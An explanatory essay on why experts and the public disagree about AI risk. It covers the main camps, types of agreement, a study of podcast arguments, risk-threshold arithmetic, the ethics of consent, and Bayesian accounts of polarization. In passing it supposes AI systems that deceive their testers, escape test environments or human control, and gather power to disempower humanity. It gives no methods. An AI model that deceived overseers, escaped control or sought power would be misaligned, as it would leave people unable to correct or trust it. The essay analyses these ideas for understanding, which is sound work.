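# Why people disagree about AI risk, and whether a shared understanding can form and last

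## What a shared understanding of AI risk would be

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The term covers both a scammer using a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings and an AI system that no government can switch off. Two people can argue about AI risk while one is thinking of fraud and the other of human extinction.

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a report that attempts a common list of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the harms of general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, that can do many kinds of task) into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, blackmail, fake intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical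 weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, which come from widespread use, are job losses and a weakening of people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The report has no separate entry for extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. Extinction is an outcome, and people mostly connect it with loss of control.

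Even the list is open to dispute. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities, and left the wider effects to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. That is a sensible division of labour, but a reader who worries mainly about biased hiring programs will not find them covered in the 2026 edition. The evidence is also uneven. Victims and police can document fraud, while the case for loss of control rests on theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

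### The main camps

People who expect loss of control have in mind future AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the most established organisation in this camp, as its example. MIRI argues that such a system would pursue goals that do not match human well-being and would gather power and resources to reach them, and that humanity would then be disempowered or killed, either deliberately or as a side effect. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development before such a system is built. Others in the camp expect this to happen gradually rather than through a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews these accounts, in which people slowly lose control of the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over running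 them.

A different camp, often working under the name of AI ethics, gives priority to present harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), one of its better-known organisations, wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a system altogether. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that AI safety sees the problem as one of control, while AI ethics sees it as one of justice. Many in AI ethics also believe that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Not all of them dismiss long-term risks, however. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes those risks seriously and objects only to making hypothetical superhuman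 systems the sole focus. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) shows from published papers that the two fields' research topics also overlap, although climate effects and management by algorithm belong mostly to ethics, and catastrophic risk and hidden backdoors in models mostly to safety.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so slowly, because firms and institutions had to learn how to use them. On this view, the pace of adoption limits how quickly AI changes society, and more capable models do not remove that limit. A normal technology can still be dangerous, as electricity and the internet were, and societies had to learn to manage those dangers.

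Accelerationists want AI built faster. In their best-known text, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, and he treats regulation as an enemy. Accelerationists also have a moral argument, which Prospect magazine has explained: they believe AI will save lives, and conclude that people alive today owe it to future generations to hurry. On this view, people will die because of delay.

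Someone can oppose early regulation without being an accelerationist. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes a group around the writers Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen who accept that AI carries real risks but doubt that anyone can predict them. They would let courts, standards bodies and individual states respond to specific harms as they appear.

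The camps also use different vocabulary. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* points out that one speaks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics. People who want different things may all applaud a politician who promises "safe AI".

### Four kinds of agreement

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish consensus on values, on beliefs about what a policy would do, and on the policy itself. Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. The people they call Pragmatists put the local community first, believed the road helped it, and wanted to keep the road. Preservationists put the forest first, believed the road harmed it, and wanted to close the road. Optimists also put the forest first,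 but wanted to keep the road because they thought it would bring tourists who would come to care about the place. Optimists therefore shared a policy with Pragmatists and a leading value with Preservationists, but no two groups held the same belief about what the road would do.

For AI it helps to split beliefs in two, since so much of the quarrel concerns things that have not happened. (In expert debates over extinction and over jobs, *Why They Disagree*, *Why They Disagree* (2025) in full, traces most of the dispute to forecasts and causes.) That gives four kinds of agreement:

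- on present facts: what AI systems can do now, and what harm they have done;
- on probabilities: how likely a named harm is by a named date;
- on policy: what a government or a company should do;
- on reasons: what the policy is for, meaning which harm it should prevent and whose interests count.

None of the four guarantees any of the others. Suppose two legislators, Ruth and Omar, must vote on a bill that would require AI companies to let an outside auditor test each leading model before release.

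| What they share | How they still differ |
|---|---|
| Present facts only | They accept the same account of today's models. Ruth thinks loss of control by 2050 is likely and backs the bill as a guard against it. Omar thinks it next to impossible and opposes the bill because it would delay new medicines. |
| Probabilities only | Both put loss of control by 2050 at one in twenty. Ruth believes that today's models already deceive their testers, finds the odds intolerable and votes yes. Omar believes that the testers misread their results, thinks the likely cures are worth the gamble and votes no. |
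| Policy only | Both vote yes. Ruth wants to catch models that could slip out of control, which she thinks likely and sees early signs of. Omar sees no such signs and thinks the idea far-fetched, but he wants to catch models that discriminate against job applicants. |
| Reasons only | Both want the law to keep humans in charge of machines. Ruth thinks today's models are close to escaping control, rates the danger high and trusts audits to reduce it. Omar thinks the models are far weaker and the danger remote, and he opposes the bill because a passed audit would lull people into relaxing. |

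A real case comes close to the row on policy. In April 2025 two widely read forecasts appeared, *AI as Normal Technology* by Narayanan and Kapoor and *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Kokotajlo's team thought it more likely than not that "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can but faster and more cheaply, would arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. That November the two teams published a joint list of what they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk.

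The two teams agreed on many points. Both accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations. Both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Both wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise inside government, and neither wanted current AI to have autonomous control over things like nuclear weapons.

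Their reasons often differed. Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed alignment research but expected other controls to help manage AI once it was in use. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected those controls to fail against superhuman systems, so they considered alignment essential. Both teams also opposed companies secretly using AI to speed up their own AI research. Kokotajlo's team feared a runaway gain in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expected outside limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, to slow any such gain, but they agreed that a rapid, secret gain would be dangerous.

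This example may not generalize, because the six people who wrote the document were all willing to sit down together and reworked each line until everyone could sign it. The measures they listed also require fairly little sacrifice. They don't include a halt to frontier development, where the difference between ten years and fifty would start to matter.

A shared understanding of AI risk here means that people of different outlooks hold roughly the same view of what the danger is and why, and know that the others hold it. This is more demanding than agreement on a policy, and Ruth and Omar can pass their bill without it. Bengio and colleagues name "a shared understanding" as their fundamental goal and make no specific policy recommendations.

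### Knowing that others agree

A shared understanding of AI risk requires at least that everyone in the group knows the same thing, and that everyone knows that everyone knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students each know that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. This is mutual knowledge, and it meets only the first requirement. Once a student says it aloud, each student knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. Philosophers call this common knowledge, and the encyclopedia credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of it, in 1969.

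The extra step changes what people are willing to do. A company director who privately fears loss of control, and believes that her rivals do not, has little reason to propose a joint slowdown. If all the directors are in her position, they all keep quiet. The Center for AI Safety tried to break this kind of silence with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks reducing extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wrote that it wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. The statement appeared on 30 May 2023, two months after Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua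 Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists.

So the signatures made it common knowledge that the signatories were worried, but did not show whether they were worried about the same thing. The sentence they signed contains no probability and no policy beyond the word "priority", and it doesn't specify how extinction would happen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed it, and two years later she set out one of the gradual scenarios that Jedlička reviews, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Other signatories had a sudden takeover in mind.

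### What time adds

Suppose that agreement forms anyway, and Ruth and Omar's bill becomes law for reasons that both of them can state. Thirty years later, the auditors may still run the same tests, even though the models have changed, the people who wrote the tests have retired, and nobody in the office can say which danger the tests were supposed to catch. A new minister may then scrap the audits as red tape, or keep them and believe that the public is safe. A rule lasts as long as officials enforce it, but a shared understanding lasts only if people who were not there at the start can still explain the danger. They are the ones who will have to rewrite the rule when the technology changes. Ball and Cowen's camp also worries about rules outlasting the beliefs behind them, because regulations are hard to undo and a law based on a mistaken forecast can bind people who no longer believe the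 forecast.

Words can change meaning in the same way. For years, people who warned about AI used "superintelligence" to mean a future threshold beyond which humanity might not survive. In September 2026 President Trump ordered a rebranding of artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence", under a temporary definition that covers technologies already in use. An opinion piece in Talking Points Memo argued that this partly weakens the warning. Even if the new usage doesn't last, a treaty about "superintelligence" drafted in 2023 could mean something else to an official who reads it in 2043.

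People can also keep a shared understanding after the facts that justified it have changed. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Someone who still repeats this in 2035 will be describing systems that are long out of use. Someone who learned that nobody can control AI, and never checks whether engineers have since found a way, may also be out of date. Forecasts can become outdated within months. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033.

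One question is whether people with different outlooks can come to agree about the danger of AI. They start with different priors and worldviews. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and a worldview is a settled picture of how society should be ordered, such as individualist or egalitarian. Narayanan and Kapoor use "worldview" more loosely, for a whole set of expectations about AI, and they warn in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Jedlička doubts that the disagreement will disappear, both because so much money depends on the answer and because many people already see intelligence, feeling or agency in AI and feel that it is intruding on what they had thought was exclusively human.

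If agreement does form, whether it lasts for decades depends on people who had no part in it. A generation is made up of people born around the same time, who experience the same events at about the same age. Collective memory is what a society, rather than any one person, retains of a past event. An official who starts her job in 2055 at age thirty will have been born two years after Hinton and Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, and she will know of it only if someone has passed it on.

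## Whether the dispute is about facts, forecasts or values

People can settle a disagreement about a fact by looking it up and one about a forecast by waiting, but neither helps much when they disagree about what matters. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to measure how much of the argument about AI comes from each kind of disagreement.

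They treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises and sort the premises into five kinds. The examples here all come from people in their material.

- **Definition:** what a word covers. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- **Present fact:** what is the case now, or was the case in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, said that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet.
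- **Forecast:** what will happen. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of today's AI, said that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- **Cause:** what leads to what. The investor Ray Dalio said that automation widens the gap in wealth.
- **Evaluation:** what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that he prefers real human interaction to the artificial kind.

All five were guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often run for two or three hours. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that they could not get. Two models worked separately on each task, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From the summary they then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind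 each one, including unstated premises that the argument needed. This gave 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

Next, the models compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, whether or not the two people had ever met. For extinction risk this made 9,182 pairs. The models discarded any pair where one person could hold both conclusions at once, which left 7,526. In these, they looked for claims that could not both be true and labelled each clash by kind. The last step was to separate derivative disagreements, which would disappear once the two people had settled some other disagreement, from root disagreements, which would not.

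### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, concluded that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The models identified seven conflicts between the two arguments and classified three of them as root disagreements.

One root disagreement is about a forecast. LeCun expects AI to improve in small steps, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add safeguards as it does. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually rewrite themselves, and come into contact with malicious people. The models classified four other clashes as consequences of this one. For example, LeCun thinks that engineers can build obedience into a machine and that AI will become safer as it improves, as turbojets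 did. Yampolskiy thinks that no test can guarantee the behaviour of a program that changes itself. This clash probably would not disappear if the two men agreed about the pace of progress, since a system could arrive slowly and still be impossible to verify.

Another root disagreement is about causes. LeCun expects many companies to build AI, so that good systems can be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy objects that extinction leaves no second chance. The models labelled the remaining root disagreement as factual. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy denies that this record applies to a disaster nobody survives.

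Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so the models revealed no clash of values. Koçak and colleagues describe the three roots of the disagreement as researchable questions. That seems right for the pace of progress, which anyone can observe, but less so for the chance of recovery, because nobody can run a trial to see whether humanity would regain control of AI after losing it.

### Extinction, jobs and companionship

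Koçak, Puranam and Truong ran the same comparison for two other debates, on jobs and on AI in human relationships, such as chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each kind, averaged over the pairs.

| Kind of premise | Extinction risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
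| Present fact | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Relatively few root disagreements are about facts, even though guests talk about facts more than anything else. In the arguments about extinction, present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements. The two sides mostly argue about what will follow from the facts rather than disputing each other's facts.

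In the debate on jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts. Optimists point out that earlier technologies created new jobs to replace the old ones, while pessimists think AI will break this pattern because it can do mental work. But two particular people may disagree about other things. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will correct itself, which are questions about causes. They also disagree about whether the change is desirable, and whether it is still an emergency if it helps people on average but harms many of them. These are questions about values, so employment figures won't settle them.

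Values matter more in the debate on companionship than in the other debates. Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with her company's chatbot make users feel better straight away. Huberman thinks that human company is better, so a chatbot could still be a bad substitute if it cheered up every user. Even in this debate, though, more of the root disagreements are about causes than about values. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot relieves loneliness or drives out human friends.

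### How far to trust the numbers

The guests on one podcast are an unusual sample. Fridman, who has a technical background, mostly invites scientists, founders and writers, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations tend towards scientific and technological arguments. A host who interviewed clergy, union organisers and parents might get different results.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the thousands of pairs on extinction come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each used many times. The researchers allowed for this by repeatedly redrawing the conclusions at random, and the excess of causes and forecasts on extinction held up. The result for companionship, which has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, did not hold up. Evaluations made up 33.4% of all disagreements in that debate, both root and derivative, against 25.6% of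 its premises, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.8 to 20.6 percentage points, so chance could explain it.

Another concern is the use of language models as coders. Two doctoral students examined 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries that the models had written, so they could have missed any errors in those summaries. They also checked only the extraction. For the later steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other. On extinction risk, the first two models traced a clash to exactly the same premises 59.9% of the time. When they did, they gave the clash the same label 84.6% of the time.

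Some of the labels look wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI systems designed to capture human intimacy "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction". The models labelled this as a present fact, but most people would read it as a condemnation. If the models often label condemnations as facts, the share for values is too low.

Speakers also leave values unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluations, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. Koçak and her co-authors reply that their method does recover these unsaid values, and that forecasters who debated for months, with ample opportunity to raise values, also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. This reply is fair as far as people's arguments go, but it doesn't explain why a person finds a forecast believable. Surveys of worldviews suggest that values can be part of the reason.

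The study's definition of an evaluation is also a problem. Evaluations take the form "X is good" or "X is bad", and the models leave out differences of emphasis, so LeCun and Yampolskiy count as agreeing about extinction. But two people can both find extinction unacceptable and still differ greatly over what they would give up to avoid a small chance of it.

### Same odds, opposite votes

Suppose that Ruth and Omar, the two legislators, now have to vote on a moratorium, an agreed halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. If development goes ahead, the world either gains B or loses L. If it halts, the world gets zero. Let p be the probability of the loss. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and halting is better when this is less than zero, which means when

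p > B/(B + L).

Ruth and Omar both put p at 5%. Omar thinks the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, so he sets L at 9B, which makes his threshold 10%. Since 5% is below that, he votes to go ahead and expects an average gain of 0.5B. Ruth sets L at 99B, which makes her threshold 1%. She votes to halt because, on her figures, going ahead loses 4B on average.

New evidence could still end their disagreement. They would both go ahead if research convinced them that p is 0.2%, and both halt if it convinced them that p is 30%. Their values lead them to different choices only while their estimate is between 1% and 10%, so more data won't help unless it moves the estimate far enough to leave that range. For disputes of this kind, Koçak and colleagues suggest negotiation or moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the other side's own values.

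### How much future people count

L depends mostly on who is counted. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts only people who are alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person could expect about 1,400 more years. In the terms of Ruth and Omar's vote, L is 40 years and B is 1,360. Going ahead then increases life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or p is below about 97%. If AI added just 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom's conclusion surprised people who knew his earlier work, which did much to make extinction from AI a subject of academic study.

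The answer changes greatly if future people count, even when the forecast for AI stays the same. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies at least 10,000 trillion future lives. If we add those lives to L, at 70 years each, and keep B as the extra years for the 8 billion or so people alive now, the threshold falls from 97% to roughly one in 60,000. This rough calculation assumes that all those future people would be born without superintelligence and would gain nothing from it, and Bostrom could challenge both assumptions.

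When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he said that he had postponed the analysis that includes future people, and that anyone who wants the best date all things considered must weigh other important factors. Häggström finds these caveats insufficient. He thinks researchers are responsible for which calculation they publish first, because politicians may act on it before the other one appears.

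Not everyone who gives the far future less weight wants to hurry AI development. AlgorithmWatch rejects longtermism, which it defines as the idea that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns, such as building a hospital, when making decisions. It wants more attention to accountability for AI instead.

### Who may gamble with other people's lives

Even if building advanced AI would turn out well on average, that may not give anyone the right to take the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and it matters that the driver asked, because he would be risking their lives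 as well as his own.

Häggström argues that AI companies should have to ask for consent too. He accepts that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. He also guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may rationally choose a dangerous operation because the disease will kill him anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and many who might have been saved would die during a long delay. The comparison shows clearly that waiting does harm. It is weaker on consent, because a heart patient accepts the risk only for himself, while a company that launches superintelligence accepts it for everyone. Häggström's opponents can answer that the people who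 would die during a moratorium did not agree to it either.

The acceptable risk also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. One reason, suggested by the threshold formula, is that a selfish actor leaves everyone else's future out of L.

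### Liberty and the cost of a halt

Ruth and Omar's calculation scores a halt at zero, which leaves out any harm from stopping. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. To enforce it, governments would have to police what people compute and perhaps what they publish. Someone who cares a great deal about free inquiry will count this as a loss. If a halt does harm C, it is better only when p is greater than (B + C)/(B + L). If Ruth came to see the loss of liberty as five times as large as the gain from AI, her threshold would rise from 1% to 6%, and at p = 5% she would vote with Omar.

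Both sides of the debate appeal to liberty. In Koçak and colleagues' catalogue of arguments made on the podcast, four guests warned that fear of doom brings harmful restrictions or draws attention away from more concrete problems. Seven others warned that a few companies or states could use powerful AI to monitor and control whole populations, perhaps permanently. So the dispute is partly about who threatens freedom, which is a question of causes. How much freedom to give up for how much safety is a question of values.

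### Whether replacement by AI would be a loss

All these calculations treat the replacement of humans by AI as a loss, but Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favour it. One podcast guest argued that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably do so for some higher purpose and would keep the universe interesting, so this would be less bad than a plague that killed everything on Earth. For someone who believes this, L is small, and an outcome that Ruth counts as the worst possible might even belong in B.

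Other guests argued that a world without conscious minds would have no value, so for them the question is whether AI can be conscious. That seems to be a question of fact, although there is no agreed way to test it. Even a confident yes wouldn't settle the matter for people who care about humanity in particular. A parent who wants her grandchildren to live, for example, would probably still object to happy machines replacing them.

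Religious belief can make the objection absolute. If God made only humans in his image, no machine can take their place, however clever or contented it is. A believer may also object to building an imitation of a person even if it is perfectly safe, a harm that neither B nor L includes. A religious belief can also act as a forecast, since someone who trusts that God won't let humanity end may put p close to zero.

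The podcast contains little about religious disagreement. A comparison made using the models did show Robert Playter, who ran the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, disagreeing over whether blasphemy is a legitimate harm. But Koçak and colleagues list 70 causal stories that guests told about extinction, and none starts from religious faith. That absence probably reflects who the guests were more than what the public believes.

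### What the threshold leaves out

Ruth and Omar can only go ahead or halt, but a real government could also wait. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk very little. The longest delays make sense when research moves at a moderate pace and each extra year still removes some of the risk. In his models, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full use, because researchers can then study the actual system. That advice depends on his assumption that safety research will advance rapidly during the pause, and on somebody being able to enforce the pause.

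War and engineered diseases would also still threaten people during a halt, and AI might have reduced some of those dangers. The formula also treats everyone alike, though an old or sick person has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old. And it allows only two outcomes, which excludes a world in which AI cures cancer and also helps a dictator stay in power.

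Finally, the example assumes that Ruth and Omar have already agreed on p, which is more than LeCun and Yampolskiy have managed.

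## Why the same evidence can leave reasonable people apart

Two people can read the same news about AI, reason without a mistake, and finish further apart than they started. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives, explains how this can happen. In its odds form, the rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. The posterior is the probability a person gives the claim after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable she thinks the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable she thinks it would be if the claim were false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, one below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its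 probability unchanged.

### A laboratory's warning

Suppose an AI laboratory warns that its newest model is dangerous because it could escape human control. Before the warning, Anna put the chance that the model was dangerous at 30%. She trusts the laboratory, and thinks it is four times as likely to give this warning if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The warning therefore raises her odds from 0.43 to 1.71, which is a probability of about 63%.

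Ben started at 5%. He suspects hype, since a company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it, so he uses a ratio of 0.5. His odds fall from 0.053 to 0.026, a probability of about 2.6%. The two readers were 25 percentage points apart before the warning and are about 60 points apart after it. Their priors alone could not have caused this, because if Ben had used Anna's ratio, the warning would have raised his probability to 17%.

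Ben's ratio needs more than distrust to justify it. If he thought the laboratory's statements were worthless, his ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 5%. To go below 1, he must think that a company with a truly dangerous model would often keep quiet, perhaps for fear of regulators, while a company with a dull one has the most to gain from making it sound fearsome. These invented figures for the chance of a warning would produce both ratios:

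| | Model could escape control | Model could not |
|---|---|---|
| Candid laboratory | 90% | 16% |
| Laboratory that hypes its products | 10% | 61% |

Anna and Ben can agree on every number in the table. Anna is 90% sure that the laboratory is candid, so she expects a warning 82% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20.5% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 4. Ben is only 20% sure, so he expects a warning 26% of the time if the model is dangerous and 52% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 0.5. After the warning, his trust in the laboratory also falls, from 20% to about 8%.

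### When moving apart is rational

Belief polarization occurs when two people with opposing views see the same data and each becomes more confident in their own view. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be rational, though many have treated it as irrational. They imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

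If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and both people agree on how the two are related, the evidence must shift their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. Their beliefs can move apart if another factor also affects the evidence and they have different priors about that factor. In the chess game, that factor is who has the white pieces, and for Anna and Ben it is how candid the laboratory is.

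Jern and his co-authors used this idea to reinterpret some well-known experiments. In one from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both groups became surer of their original view. This could be rational if each participant believed that most experts were on the other side and that researchers tend to find what they expect, because they could then dismiss the unwelcome study as biased. In a 1991 experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and both groups again became surer of their view. Supporters may have expected breakdowns to happen and be contained, while opponents may have seen any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant.

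The nuclear case is the closer parallel to AI. If engineers catch a system that has escaped its test environment, one reader will take it as evidence that the safeguards work, and another as evidence that such systems can escape.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiments cannot rule out these ways of reasoning, not that the participants actually used them. They also simulated pairs of rational people with randomly chosen probabilities, using only structures in which people can diverge. The two people moved apart in about 5% to 12% of the trials. So rational polarization can happen without careful tuning, but it is not the usual result.

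Under Bayes' rule, a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so she can't expect to become more sceptical. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization is therefore irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions, even if people's background beliefs differ as Jern and colleagues suppose. He thinks such polarization can still be rational, but he gives up the standard assumptions to defend that view.

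We can use the limit to test Ben's reasoning. If the laboratory had said nothing, then on the figures in the table his probability should have risen to 7.5% and Anna's should have fallen to about 9%, so they would have nearly agreed. If Ben would also have found silence reassuring, he is not following Bayes' rule, and he may instead be judging evidence by whether it suits his side.

### Aumann's theorem

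So far, Anna and Ben have not talked to each other. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither reveals it.

In his example, two people each privately toss the same coin once, without knowing its bias. The first sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the second sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

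The proof starts with E, everything that the two people commonly know about their situation. The first person may have seen any of several things consistent with E, but her probability must be the same number, q, in every case, or it would not be common knowledge. Someone with her prior who knew only E would therefore also assign probability q. By the same argument, someone with the second person's prior who knew only E would assign the second person's probability, r. Since the priors are the same, q and r are equal.

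Each of the theorem's premises is doubtful for AI risk. The prior covers everything a person would believe before seeing any evidence, including how far to trust laboratories. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information would assign the same probabilities. Aumann noted that his result might count against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other do disagree. *Why They Disagree* mentions that opposing experts on AI converged very little after months of structured argument, which is hard to explain if they merely had different information.

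Common knowledge also requires more than each person knowing the other's number. Aumann constructed a case with four equally likely possibilities in which one person puts the probability of an event at 1/2 and the other puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's number, yet they differ because the second person can't be sure that the first knows her number. With AI, people often doubt that the stated number is what the speaker believes. Ben discounts the laboratory's warning as advertising, so he will discount its chief executive's estimate of the probability of disaster for the same reason.

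The two people must also have the same event in mind, and in arguments about AI risk they often don't. Finally, each must update by Bayes' rule and know that the other does. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. In the AI dispute, people who are worried about the risk suspect that money biases the sceptics' judgment, and the sceptics suspect that science fiction has too much influence on the worried.

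### What talking could achieve

Common knowledge can develop during a conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible observations will reach the same posterior if they keep announcing their probabilities and revising them. Each announcement rules out some of what the speaker might have seen. In some of their examples, both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities round after round, which can look like stubbornness, and then suddenly agree because each repetition was informative.

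The same two economists went further in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proving that any finite exchange of probabilities, however odd, could be the start of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior. Both might say 25% twice, for example, and then jump to 75%. The one exception is that if one person claims to be 100% sure and the other doesn't agree at once, they can't both be rational. We therefore can't conclude from a transcript of an AI debate that someone was irrational merely because nobody changed their mind. But if Yampolskiy literally means that permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, he is claiming certainty, and a rational listener who shares his prior would have to agree.

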